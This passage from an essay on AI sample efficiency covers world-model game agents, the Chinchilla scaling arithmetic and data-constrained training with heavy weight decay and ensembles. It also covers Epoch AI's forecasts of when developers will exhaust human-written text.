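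The search usually finds a better move than the program's first guess, so training shifts that guess towards the search result. The program also reanalyses old play with its newest world model and trains on the results, so it uses each real step many times.

Wang and colleagues scale the scores so that random play gets 0 and a human player gets 1. EfficientZero V2 had a mean score of 2.43 and a median of 1.29. It beat the human score in 15 games and fell below it in 11, with some very large margins in both directions.

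| Game | Random play | Person | EfficientZero V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 400.1 |
| Demon Attack | 152 | 1,971 | 22,774 |
| Asterix | 210 | 8,503 | 61,810 |
| Ms Pacman | 307 | 6,952 | 2,251 |
| Seaquest | 68 | 42,055 | 1,974 |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 100 |
| Freeway | 0 | 29.6 | 0 |

Breakout and Demon Attack account for about two-fifths of the average, so the median is the better summary. This program scored zero in Freeway, but an older one, CURL, scored 26.7 under the same limit, so the failure is specific to this program.

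In nine of the games, the human score was higher than that of any program Wang and colleagues compared. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* finds that machines win comfortably at games of quick reactions with frequent rewards, while people win where a reward comes only after a long series of correct moves or where the player has to explore a maze. A program can't search for a reward it has never encountered, but a person who sees a locked door suspects that there is a key. AI research probably has more in common with the games people win, such as Private Eye, than with quick-reaction games such as Breakout, because a good result may depend on weeks of earlier choices.

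Byrnes doubts that such programs should be compared with people. A person who replays a chess game in his head has stopped attending to the world, so for people mental practice replaces experience instead of adding to it. Byrnes made the same point in 2021 about AlphaZero, a board-game program that trained on 40 million games against itself. He said he would still care about the 40 million even if all but 100 had taken place "in its head". His objection is fair if the aim is to understand the brain. But he grants that these methods are useful to someone with plenty of compute and strictly limited data, as an AI company would be if it had run short of data.

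### Learning Minecraft from recordings

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes a program, Dreamer 4, that had to learn to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft without any live practice. Its training data was 2,541 hours of other people's play, recorded with their mouse and keyboard actions. That is less than six months of waking life. Experienced players take about 20 minutes and some 24,000 actions to get a diamond.

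Dreamer 4 first learned a world model by predicting how the recorded video would continue. It then learned to imitate the players on 20 tasks and to predict when a task would earn a reward. Finally, it was trained by reinforcement learning entirely inside the world model, starting from situations in the recordings.

Hafner and colleagues then tested Dreamer 4 in 1,000 new Minecraft worlds, for 60 minutes each. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of them, an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found diamonds in 0.7%. No earlier program had found diamonds without live practice. OpenAI's VPT, the strongest earlier program trained only on recordings, had used about 100 times as much video and rarely got past making sticks. Dreamer 4 improved sample efficiency a great deal but was still a very poor player by human standards.

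Its predecessor, DreamerV3, did practise in the live game and found diamonds without any human recordings, within 100 million steps (*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023)). That is about 58 days of play at the game's usual 20 steps a second.

Hafner and colleagues also trained the world model with most of the mouse and keyboard records hidden. With all the video but only 100 hours of recorded actions, the model kept at least 85% of the benefit of having the actions for every hour, so it learned mostly from the video alone. Companies have far more video without recorded actions than with them, so a method like this could in principle train on much more video.

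Reinforcement learning for language models has no comparable world model, and often it doesn't need one. Another of the essay's commenters points out that for a coding task, running the program often takes less compute and is more accurate than imagining the result. The commenter makes an exception for large training runs, which are slow. These runs are among the most expensive experiments in AI research, so a model that predicted their outcomes well would save a lot of compute. Nobody has yet demonstrated a world model that works across the range of things language models do.

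### What evolution could have supplied

Some people attribute humans' faster learning to evolution. They argue that billions of years of selection served as pretraining, so counting only what one person sees in a lifetime is unfair. Patel objects that the genome is too small to hold the result of that pretraining. He puts the genome at 3 gigabytes, of which only 1–2% codes for proteins, while the parameters of a leading model take up terabytes.

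His figure is too generous. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs, and each takes two bits to record because it is one of four possibilities. That makes 6 billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes. The brain has roughly 150 trillion connections, so even if the genome described nothing else, it would have only one bit for every 25,000 of them. Evolution can't have set the connections one by one, so most of what an adult knows must come from experience.

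A short description can still have a large effect. For example, the code that defines and trains a neural network is tiny compared with the finished parameters, but a poor choice in that code can ruin the result. Patel accepts this point and thinks evolution probably found good settings for the learning process and good loss functions (the measures of success that learning tries to improve). The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone argued on Patel's podcast that the loss functions were the more important discovery.

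Innate drives such as hunger, pain and curiosity could play that part, and the evidence is strongest for curiosity. Agent57, a program that earns extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, beat the standard human score on all 57 games of a larger Atari set, including Private Eye. It played for far longer than two hours, so its results show that curiosity can help a learner succeed at such games, but not that curiosity makes learning fast.

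Evolution may also have supplied some starting assumptions. Dubey and colleagues cite research showing that two-month-old babies, who have had little time to learn from experience, expect an object to move as a single connected whole. Children start grouping things by similarity at three to five months, and recognise individual objects quickly and accurately only at about 18 to 24 months. Removing the cues that appear earliest in children also slowed players the most.

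It is uncertain how hard any of this would be to copy. A curiosity reward takes little code, and researchers have already written several, but drives that evolution tuned over hundreds of millions of years might take a lot of compute to rediscover. Byrnes, who has written a lot about innate drives, doubts that they explain much of the gap, and attributes most of it to an undiscovered kind of learning that uses a world model.

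Patel also has an objection that doesn't depend on the size of the genome. If pretraining on trillions of tokens only gives a model what evolution gave humans, a pretrained model should learn its next skill with about as little training as an educated adult needs. But Patel says that pretrained models need a hundred professors to learn one more programming language, and an adult doesn't. Similarly, a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, while millions of hours of demonstrations have not yet made robots good at complex, open-ended work.

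### Learning from a single example

Large language models, unlike the small BabyLM ones, can also learn from examples in a prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. A leading model can often use a new notation correctly after seeing one example, and it can usually write working code for an unfamiliar programming interface after reading the documentation once. This learning changes only the temporary values that the network computes as it reads the prompt, not its parameters.

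*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* treats this as the right comparison to a teenager's driving lessons, because both learners start with a great deal of experience. It is a fairer measure of how quickly a system can pick up something new than the number of pretraining tokens. But it doesn't refute Patel, whose example is of a different kind. His hundred professors are the experts whom companies pay to make a model reliably good at a whole field. Using a new interface from its manual is a smaller achievement, and mostly recombines skills the model already has.

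In-context learning is also temporary. A person who learns a notation on Monday still knows it on Tuesday, while a model has to read the example again in each new conversation. A company can easily give every copy of a model the same notes, but notes are a poor substitute for long practice. One commenter on the essay expects AI built with current methods to remain slow at learning deep skills until someone makes a breakthrough, and therefore doesn't expect it to lead quickly to superintelligence.

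The ARC-AGI puzzles test whether a system can learn an abstract rule from a few examples. The solver sees several pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The essay treats the past two years' progress as a sign that models with richer representations need fewer examples, approaching the number people need. Another commenter thinks even these puzzles favour people, because they rely on human visual habits. If so, the scores understate how well models learn rules. But developers can also train models on practice puzzles of the same type, which can raise scores by covering more of the test's rules in training, without making the models learn faster.

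An AI system that invents a new training method could write a manual for it, and other copies could probably follow the manual the same day. They would have more trouble learning in which cases the method fails and which variation to try next. Human researchers mostly learn these things by using a method for months.

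## Training language models on a fixed amount of text with unlimited compute

A developer with plenty of compute but limited text can train a larger model, repeat the same text many times during training, or train several models and combine their predictions. Each method uses more compute to reduce the amount of text needed. Experiments since 2025 show that combining the methods can reduce it considerably, at least for small models.

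### The most that extra parameters can save

In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained language models of many sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to their losses. Researchers call it the Chinchilla scaling law, after a model the team built with it:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the validation loss, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens, each used once. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, since nobody can predict text perfectly. A/N^a is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and B/D^b is the extra loss from having too little text. A and B set the size of these losses, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. Besiroglu and colleagues checked the fit in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) and give the original values as E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.3392 and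 b = 0.2849.

Because the law simply adds the two shortage terms, a larger model shrinks the first and leaves the second alone. Patel argues from this on the Dwarkesh Podcast that size can't bring models anywhere near human sample efficiency. He says that even infinitely many parameters would cut the data needed by only about a factor of ten. He doesn't show the working, but it is short:

1. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so on a fixed budget a 1% larger model has to make do with 1% less text.
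2. At the best split, a small shift either way gains nothing. Making the model 1% larger cuts the parameter term by a percent, and using 1% less text raises the text term by b percent. At the best split these cancel, so a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b.
3. The parameter term is therefore b/a times the text term, and the two add up to (1 + b/a) × B/D^b.
4. With infinitely many parameters, the parameter term vanishes. The text term can then grow to (1 + b/a) times its old size before the loss returns to where it was.
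5. The text term grows that much when D shrinks by a factor of (1 + b/a)^(1/b).

This factor is 8.5 with the original constants. Besiroglu and colleagues corrected the exponents to about 0.348 and 0.366, which gives 7.1. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) refitted the law to newer models and text, and its exponents of 0.283 and 0.435 also give 8.5. Patel's figure of ten is slightly high, but he is right that the choice of constants hardly matters.

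The size of the saving depends more on how the original model was trained. Patel assumes a developer who has split compute optimally between parameters and text, but many developers train a small model on more text than is optimal because small models are cheap to run. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) mentions models with 2,000 training tokens per parameter, compared with the 20 or so that the Chinchilla law recommends. A model with 7.5 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens has so few parameters for its data that, by the original Chinchilla formula, an infinitely large model could match it with about one-eightieth of the text. That saving is much bigger than Patel's, but far smaller than a 75,000-fold gap with an adult.

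### Whether the brain's size explains its efficiency

Patel was answering a popular argument that models may only have to grow by another factor of ten or a hundred to learn as efficiently as people. Larger models need less text to reach a given loss, and the brain may be much larger than any current model. It has at least 100 trillion synapses, while Patel guesses that the largest models have about 5 trillion parameters. If a synapse is roughly equivalent to one parameter, the brain is about 20 times larger than those models.

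The argument is somewhat plausible on biological grounds. An animal has only one lifetime in which to collect data, but evolution can enlarge its brain, though a larger brain needs more food. We would therefore expect evolution to produce a very large network that learns from very little data.

However, the Chinchilla formula gives the argument almost no support. It predicts a loss of about 3.9 for a network with 150 trillion parameters that sees 100 million tokens once, the same as for a model with 50 million parameters trained on 850 million tokens. Even the smallest GPT-2 has more than twice as many parameters as that smaller model, and a 12-year-old speaks far better than any GPT-2. Either size isn't what makes the brain efficient, or the brain learns in a way that the formula doesn't describe. Hoffmann and colleagues also didn't fit the formula to any model with nearly as many parameters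 per token as this example, and nobody knows how many parameters a synapse is worth.

Later work has found a flaw in the formula. Because it simply adds its two terms, it predicts that cutting the text from 400 million tokens to 100 million should hurt models of every size equally. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the cut hurts larger models more, and that a formula in which model size and data interact fits better. *Skaling* (2026) found that a formula with such an interaction reduced the error in predicting larger models by about two-thirds on one large collection of training runs, though it barely improved the most distant predictions. These findings don't support the brain-size argument, because if scarce text hurts large models most, extra parameters help less when text is scarce.

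### Repeating text without memorising it

Patel's bound applies to training in which the model sees each token once. According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that repeating a text up to four times helps almost as much as using fresh text, but that the gains fade quickly after that. Kim and colleagues, at Stanford, asked what a developer could achieve beyond that point with unlimited compute.

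Researchers took 200 million tokens of web text and first tried making more passes over it with a larger model. Both changes helped up to a point, then made results worse. After too many passes, the model began to overfit, meaning that it memorised its training text and its loss on new text rose. A tenfold increase in parameters improved the loss by less than 0.1, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

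The remedy was an old technique called weight decay, which shrinks all the parameters slightly towards zero at every training step. A parameter then stays large only if many examples keep pushing it up, which makes it harder for the model to store one-off details. Nearly everyone sets weight decay to 0.1 out of habit, but Kim and colleagues found that the best value for their two largest models was 3.2, about 30 times the usual. With that change, larger models once again did better than smaller ones, up to 1.4 billion parameters, which is 140 times what the Chinchilla law recommends for so little text.

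Kim and colleagues next trained an ensemble, a group of models that differed only in their random starting parameters and the order of the text, and averaged the models' predictions. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models beat the estimated limit for a single model of any size. To explain this, they cite a theory by Allen-Zhu and Li that a text may contain several clues to the right next word, and that a single model tends to learn one of them while separately trained models learn different ones. Consistent with this theory, large ensembles did best when their members were slightly overfitted, with twice the passes over the text and half the weight decay that suited a single model.

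| Training recipe for 200 million tokens | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| Usual weight decay, best model size and number of passes | 3.75 |
| One model of 300 million parameters, heavy weight decay | 3.57 |
| One infinitely large model, heavy weight decay (extrapolated) | 3.43 |
| One model of 300 million parameters, distilled from eight | 3.36 |
| Eight models of 300 million parameters | 3.32 |
| Infinitely many models of 300 million parameters (extrapolated) | 3.27 |
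| Infinitely many infinitely large models (extrapolated) | 3.17 |

The drop in loss from 3.75 to 3.17 means that the ensemble gives the correct next token about 1.8 times as much probability, on a geometric average. Kim and colleagues estimate that the usual recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match it. That estimate depends on two extrapolations to infinity, the second based on the results of the first. The best ensemble they actually trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, did as well as the usual recipe would with 3.75 times as much text. Under their rule for choosing the number of passes, each model would have made 16 passes over the text, so the ensemble would have taken about 80 times the compute of one such model making a single pass.

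The table also shows that Patel's bound can change with a better training recipe, because his formula gives the benefit of adding parameters while the recipe stays fixed. On the same text, the estimated loss with infinitely many parameters is 3.43 for a single model and 3.17 for an ensemble.

Running eight models to predict every token would take a lot of compute, so Kim and colleagues compressed the ensemble into a single small model, a technique called distillation. They had the ensemble generate new text, then trained a new 300-million-parameter model on a mix of that text and the original. The small model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage. Surprisingly, text from a single model could also be used to train a model of the same size that outperformed it, an early hint that model-generated text can help models learn more from a small collection.

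### Teaching a trained model something new

AI companies more often train a capable model further, on a small amount of text about something it does badly, than start from nothing with 200 million tokens. Kim and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.2 3B, an open model from Meta, using 4 billion tokens from a 73-billion-token collection of mathematical text. They measured the average score on three mathematics tests.

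| Further training on mathematical text | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 24.3 |
| 4 billion tokens, published settings | 30.6 |
| The same, with smaller batches | 34.5 |
| The same, with repeated passes as well | 35.8 |
| Eight such models averaged | 40.6 |
| All 73 billion tokens, published settings | 39.2 |

The reported 17.5-fold saving comes from a generous comparison. About half of the improvement came from smaller batches (updating the model after fewer examples) and repeated passes over the same text, and the model trained on all 73 billion tokens used neither. Still, this experiment comes closest to the situation of an AI system that has just invented a method and has very little text about it. A new method would be harder to learn, because the text here covered ordinary mathematics, which was certainly in the model's earlier training data.

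### The Slowrun competition

In February 2026 the research company Q Labs started *NanoGPT Slowrun*, a contest to train a language model on 100 million tokens of web text. The entry with the lowest validation loss wins, rather than the one that trains fastest, as in many other contests. Some tracks limit the training time, but the unlimited track allows up to 64 of Nvidia's H100 chips for a week.

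The organisers convert a loss into a measure of data efficiency by comparing it with the losses of reference models trained on between 100 million and 2 billion tokens. An entry that matches the reference model trained on 1 billion tokens counts as ten times as data-efficient. The table shows some of the records converted this way, assuming a machine with eight chips unless the record lists more.

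| Date (2026) | Entry | Loss | Chip-hours | Data saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February | One model of 2.7 billion parameters | 3.402 | 6 | 3.9 |
| 27 February | Eight of these averaged | 3.264 | 54 | 5.2 |
| 7 March | Each model also learns from the one before | 3.126 | 130 | 8.0 |
| 19 March | Larger ensemble that reuses some layers | 3.045 | 700 | 10.1 |
| 23 April | More models and several design changes | 3.001 | 2,200 | 12.1 |

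Q Labs puts the cost of the first entry at $12. At the same hourly price, the April record cost about $4,200. So threefold better data efficiency took about 350 times the compute, even with skilled people improving the method every few days.

In June, Mandal, Berman and colleagues at Q Labs and Princeton published *q0* (2026), a way to build an ensemble with less compute. They note that training every member from scratch wastes most of the compute, so their program takes many models from a few long runs instead. Every two passes through the data, it raises the learning rate (the size of each adjustment), which moves the model out of its current solution. It then lowers the rate until the model settles into another solution, and saves a copy.

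Each new copy also learns to match the probabilities that the previous copy gave to every possible next token. These are more informative than the text alone, which shows only that the next word was "sofa", while the previous copy may have rated "couch" almost as likely. Finally, the program uses a small sample of unseen text to weight each copy. It often gives a high weight to copies that are mediocre by themselves but right where the others are wrong.

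With 256 passes in total, this method brought the loss to 3.003. It needed only about 56 passes to match eight separately trained models that had used 256 between them. Mandal and colleagues then scaled up to 960 passes, which nearly quadrupled the compute, lowered the loss to 2.987 and raised the saving from 12.0-fold to 12.9-fold.

The 12.9-fold saving is cumulative and measured against weak reference models. Mandal and colleagues' own model reached a loss of 3.80 after one ordinary pass and 3.37 after four. On the reference curve, those losses already count as 2.3-fold and 4-fold savings. Ensembles and the other heavy techniques account for the remaining factor of about 3.2, similar to the 3.75 that Kim and colleagues measured.

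Training this way takes a lot of compute. The program processes 96 billion tokens over 960 passes, about 75 times the 1.29 billion that a model would process by seeing 12.9 times as much fresh text once. That comparison leaves out the compute needed to run some layers five times per token and to consult the previous copy. Using the result also takes a lot of compute, because every model in the ensemble has to make its own prediction. The best score came from using all the saved copies that the weighting selected, though 16 did nearly as well in the 256-pass version. Distillation should remove most of this extra computation, but Mandal and colleagues haven't tried it.

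Q Labs has since worked on making the returns from extra compute predictable. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with 100 million tokens, earlier training recipes would give worse results beyond about 10¹⁹ operations. Those recipes kept settings such as weight decay fixed, although the best values change with scale. Doubling the number of passes through the text, for example, raises the best weight decay by a factor of about 1.6. With the right settings and ensembles, the loss kept falling, from 3.27 at 10¹⁹ operations to under 3.20 at 10²⁰, while the earlier recipe never got below 3.35.

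Some reported savings disappear once the comparison is fair. Several teams had found that diffusion language models, which learn to restore hidden words, learn more from repeated text than ordinary models do. Xu and colleagues reproduced this with the usual weight decay, where the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary model 3.88. With heavy weight decay, the losses were 3.48 and 3.42. The diffusion figure is only an upper limit on that model's true loss, so the two are about equal. Hiding random words helps an ordinary model slightly, even with heavy weight decay. Xu and colleagues estimate that this is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much text, but it requires an extra run through the network at each training step.

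### How much of the human gap this closes

If a leading model could use 12.9 times less text, the 75,000-fold gap between a 15-trillion-token training set and an adult's 200 million words would shrink to about 5,800-fold. Closing it completely would take more than four such improvements multiplied together. Multiplying 12.9 by Patel's 8.5 as well would be a mistake, because the Slowrun models are already hundreds of times larger than the Chinchilla law recommends for 100 million tokens, so they already have most of the gain available from increasing size.

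Slowrun's 100 million tokens are about as much language as a child hears, which allows a more direct comparison than the ratio of word counts. After 960 passes over the text, the q0 ensemble correctly answered 81% of the questions on a test of basic science and 49% on another science test made up of grade-school questions, most with four options. It scored 68% on a test of everyday physical sense with two options per question, where guessing would score about 50%. So from this much text, with far more repetition than a child gets, the ensemble learned some science but not much about how objects behave. The comparison is imperfect because web text differs from talk at home, and children also learn from what they see.

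Patel thinks the size of the gap means that humans are "on a different scaling curve altogether". The results of Kim and colleagues are consistent with that view. They repeated their experiments with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens and fitted a curve of loss against data for each recipe. The exponents were all 0.23 or 0.24. Their improvements therefore act like multiplying the amount of text by a constant. They don't increase the model's gain from each further doubling of the data, though a larger gain per doubling is one way a learner could become thousands of times more sample-efficient.

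### Trillions of tokens

Kim and colleagues' curves imply that the data saving would stay near fivefold at any scale, but even that is uncertain for leading models, which train on about 10,000 times more text than the study's largest collection. Q Labs chose 100 million tokens so that entrants could afford to try radical ideas, and calls the behaviour at larger scales "an open empirical question".

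Qin and colleagues are more pessimistic about repetition. They trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters on up to 30 billion fresh tokens and estimated how much fresh text each repeated token was worth. Repeated tokens were worth less in larger models and when there was more fresh text per parameter. At 20 tokens per parameter, their formula implies that repetition, over any number of passes, can add at most the equivalent of about four times the original text for a model with 600 million parameters, and about 20% of the original for one with a trillion.

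These forecasts conflict, and neither deserves much trust. A trillion parameters is more than 1,600 times the largest model that Qin and colleagues trained, and they didn't try ensembles, which gave Kim and colleagues more than half of their saving. We would learn much more from an experiment with a few hundred billion tokens than from further work on the curves, but dozens of passes and several models would make it expensive.

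No company could simply copy the q0 recipe at full scale. In the same proportions, a 15-trillion-token collection would need a model of 270 trillion parameters and 960 passes. Training would take about 2 × 10³¹ operations, roughly 350,000 times the compute of a single pass at 20 tokens per parameter. Companies are more likely to use these techniques where text is scarce and valuable, as in the mathematics experiment, and the compute needed is far smaller. Even then, they would have to find the compute, which is harder if the supply of chips is fixed.

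### Lower loss and better generalisation

All these savings are reductions in the text a model needs to reach a given loss on new text of the same kind. People are efficient in a broader sense, because they can apply what they learn to situations unlike the ones they learned it in.

Loss tracks simple abilities fairly well. Kim and colleagues chose their best recipes by loss alone, then ran three benchmarks, and the models with lower loss made fewer errors. But the same drop in loss can raise some scores much more than others. When Xu and colleagues hid random words during training, their largest model's loss fell by 0.03. Its score rose by 10 points on a reading test and 2 points on a science test, while two of the eight measures showed no gain. The data savings that Mandal and colleagues calculate from benchmark scores are noisier still, because an improvement of only 1.6 percentage points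 raised their estimate from 12-fold to 16-fold, and each test had a margin of error of about one point.

A more revealing test would be whether these models can learn a new task from a few examples in a prompt. The small BabyLM models couldn't, and the ability seems to require training on a few billion tokens. The q0 run processes far more than that, but only by repeating the same 100 million tokens 960 times. If repetition is enough to produce the ability, compute can replace data for something close to the human skill of learning from a few examples. The q0 benchmarks don't test this, because their prompts contain no examples.

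## The supply of human-written text

Leading developers have rarely had to rely on hundreds of passes or large ensembles, because they could usually collect more text. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, has made the best-known forecasts of when they will no longer be able to do so. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) contains the first forecast, which Epoch revised heavily in 2024. The revision estimates when the largest training sets will be as large as the stock of public text written by people.

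### How much usable text there is

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that Google's index holds 250 billion web pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token is about four bytes, so the index holds roughly 440 trillion tokens. Once they allow for the uncertainty in each number, their median is 510 trillion, with a 95% range of 130 to 2,100 trillion. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about the number of pages.

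Much of this text isn't worth training on. In one experiment Epoch AI cites, a model did best on about a tenth of a raw web crawl, and adding the rest was no better than repeating that tenth. Epoch concludes that developers can use 10% to 40% of web text after removing duplicates. But a model can also train on good text more than once, which Epoch counts as multiplying the stock by two to five. With values near the middle of both ranges, 510 trillion × 0.2 × 3 gives about 300 trillion tokens, which is Epoch's central estimate of the effective stock. Its 90% range is 100 to 1,000 trillion.

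Only about 100 trillion of those tokens are distinct text, and the rest are repeats of it. The total would rise if the heavier repetition that works in small experiments also worked at this scale.

### When demand catches up

Villalobos and colleagues project demand for training data in two ways and weight them equally. The first extends the past trend. Across about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024, training sets grew 2.4-fold a year, and the largest had reached about 10 trillion tokens by 2024. The second starts from forecasts of training compute. If training takes 6 operations per parameter per token, and developers use the 20 tokens per parameter that are optimal under the Chinchilla law, a run with C operations needs √(20C/6) tokens. Limits on money, chips and electricity eventually slow the growth of compute, so this method projects slower growth in demand after about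 2030.

Both ways of projecting demand assume the recommended ratio or something close to it, but many developers train smaller models on more text to make them cheaper to run. Llama 3 70B was trained on about ten times the recommended number of tokens per parameter, and the 8-billion-parameter version on nearly a hundred times. On a fixed compute budget, the amount of text needed grows with the square root of the ratio, because the model shrinks as the text grows. A ratio five times higher therefore takes 2.2 times as much text, and a ratio a hundred times higher takes ten times as much.

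The table shows a simplified projection that uses only the past trend and assumes the stock grows by 5% a year, the middle of the paper's range. All figures are in trillions of tokens.

| Year | Effective stock | Demand at 20 tokens per parameter | At 100 per parameter | At 2,000 per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 300 | 10 | 22 | 100 |
| 2025 | 315 | 24 | 54 | 240 |
| 2026 | 331 | 58 | 129 | 576 |
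| 2027 | 347 | 138 | 309 | 1,380 |
| 2028 | 365 | 332 | 742 | 3,320 |
| 2029 | 383 | 796 | 1,780 | 7,960 |

Demand passes the stock after 4.1 years at the recommended ratio, 3.1 years at five times that ratio, and 1.3 years at a hundred times. Epoch's full model gives almost the same results, with dates of 2028, 2027 and 2025. Its 80% range for when developers will have used the whole stock is 2026 to 2032.

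The date when demand exhausts the stock depends little on the size of the stock. If there were 1,000 trillion usable tokens instead of 300 trillion, demand growing at this rate would exhaust them only about a year and a half later. The growth rate matters more and is easier to check.

### How the forecasts have done

In 2022 Epoch AI predicted that developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026, though its later summary of the forecast gives the year as 2024. It estimated the stock at about 10 trillion tokens, roughly half from books, papers and other curated sources. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, so training sets exceeded that estimate by the predicted date. Developers did not run out of text, because they had learned that carefully filtered web pages worked as well as curated text for training, which made the stock five times larger, and that repeating text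 did little harm.

The 2022 forecast predicted demand for text fairly accurately but was badly wrong about supply. The 2024 estimate could be wrong in the same way, because it also depends on which text developers currently know how to use.

It is too early to judge the 2024 forecast, but its assumption about growth can be compared with the sizes developers have disclosed since. Most of the figures below come from the developers, Epoch AI's database and Tramel's tracker of technical reports.

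| Released | Model | Training tokens (trillions) |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Llama 3 | 15 |
| September 2024 | Qwen2.5 | 18 |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | 15 |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout | 40 |
| April 2025 | Qwen3 | 36 |
| July 2025 | Kimi K2 | 15.5 |
| August 2025 | GLM-4.5 | 23 |
| January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | about 30 |
| February 2026 | Trinity Large | 17 |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek-V4 | more than 32 |

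The largest training sets of 2025 were well above the 24 trillion tokens in the simplified projection, but the largest one here from 2026 is well below the projected 58 trillion. DeepSeek's training set slightly more than doubled in the 16 months between V3 and V4, growing about 1.8-fold a year. If the largest sets kept growing at that rate from 32 trillion tokens, they would reach the limit in late 2030, still within Epoch's range.

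Some of these totals also contain less human text than they seem to. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* reports that the company made the model by training an earlier one on about 15 trillion additional tokens of mixed text and images. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes training data that combines curated web text with synthetic data.

The table has a serious gap because the companies with the strongest models rarely publish these numbers. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but gives no figure. Epoch's database lists 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which would be far above the trend. That figure appears to have been calculated from the model's estimated compute, so it is weak evidence.

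Epoch AI's later work has revised its estimate of how fast training sets grow more than its estimate of the stock of text. *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025, still puts the stock at 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens and says training runs could use all of it before 2030. It puts growth in training sets at 2.7-fold a year, while Epoch's database page puts it at 3.7-fold. Neither rate fits the training-set sizes disclosed in 2026.

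### Web text grows far more slowly than compute

Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. A developer who keeps the same ratio of tokens to parameters needs about 2.2 (√5) times as much text each year. By contrast, Epoch AI expected in 2024 that the text on the web would grow by about 50% by 2030.

A growing share of new text isn't written by humans. *Creeping AI* (Jassem, 2026) reports that one in three new web pages shows signs of AI generation. The AI Downside's *Model Collapse* (2026) attributes a similar finding to the Pew Research Center, which looked at pages published since ChatGPT appeared.

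Hiring people to write more would barely help. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Developers do pay experts to write, but for much smaller amounts of specialised material.

### Blocked, licensed and private text

Website owners have been closing off part of the stock. In a 2024 audit of C4, a widely used collection of web text, Shayne Longpre and colleagues found that within a year the owners of about 5% of the text had told AI companies not to crawl it at all. The share was about 28% among the most important and actively maintained sources. Losing 28% of the whole stock would bring the date forward by only about five months on the simplified projection. The loss matters more for recent news and expert discussion, which older copies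 of the web don't contain.

Companies can regain some of this supply by licensing text. O'Brien (2024), writing for the Associated Press, described deals for text from Reddit and news organisations, and DeepSeek says it trained V4 on licensed data as well as public web pages. Companies may be able to buy much more. Epoch AI noted in 2024 that the top laboratories spent far less on data than on compute, and expected this spending pattern to reverse if data became the tighter limit.

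Private text is the largest reserve. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media and messaging apps each hold around a quadrillion tokens, which would bring the total supply to about 3 quadrillion before filtering. Adding this text would delay running out by only about a year and a half. They doubt that developers could use most of it, because training on private messages would violate people's privacy, the text is split among rival companies, and much of it is poorly written.

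### What developers did as the limit approached

Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's pretraining losses have fallen much faster since early 2026 than before. If text had become the main constraint, we might instead expect progress to have slowed as training sets levelled off. This is only one company's measure, but it is hard to reconcile with a general shortage of text.

Developers had found cheaper ways to improve their models than collecting more text. In September 2025, researchers at Epoch AI explained that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it focused on the later stages of training and used a smaller model. Transformer adds that a chip shortage held back very large pretraining runs, and that companies were using a lot of compute for experiments to find better training methods. Grok 4 had a record-size training set but was not clearly better than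 GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

Reinforcement learning also needs much less human text. *AI in 2030* cites an estimate that DeepSeek used only tens of millions of tokens of human-written material with checkable answers to train its R1 model to reason. The model generated trillions of tokens as it tried to find those answers.

Pictures and video could extend the supply further, though Epoch's estimates of how much vary widely. In its 2024 paper, Epoch estimated that images were equivalent to 300 trillion text tokens and video to 1,350 trillion, too little to delay a shortage for long. In its 2025 report, Epoch said such data might multiply the public stock by ten or more, but was unsure how much the data would improve the abilities people value.

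The disclosed training sets are still far below the estimated stock, so none of this shows that running out of text would be harmless. Developers slowed down before they reached the limit, at least partly for other reasons. At the limit, they could enlarge their models while keeping the text fixed. Epoch AI estimates that this could match the gains from up to a hundredfold increase in compute before levelling off. That is close to what the 8.5-fold data saving from infinitely many parameters implies, since the best use of extra compute is to increase text and parameters together.

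### A fixed stock and better software

Epoch's projection assumes that companies keep adding chips, but a software intelligence explosion is not supposed to need more chips. The largest known training run, Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If 20 tokens per parameter is optimal, a run of that size needs about 41 trillion tokens, which developers can already collect. Exhausting the stock of human-written text would take about 5 × 10²⁸ operations, a hundred times as many. So if the number of chips stayed fixed, the projected exhaustion date would not apply.

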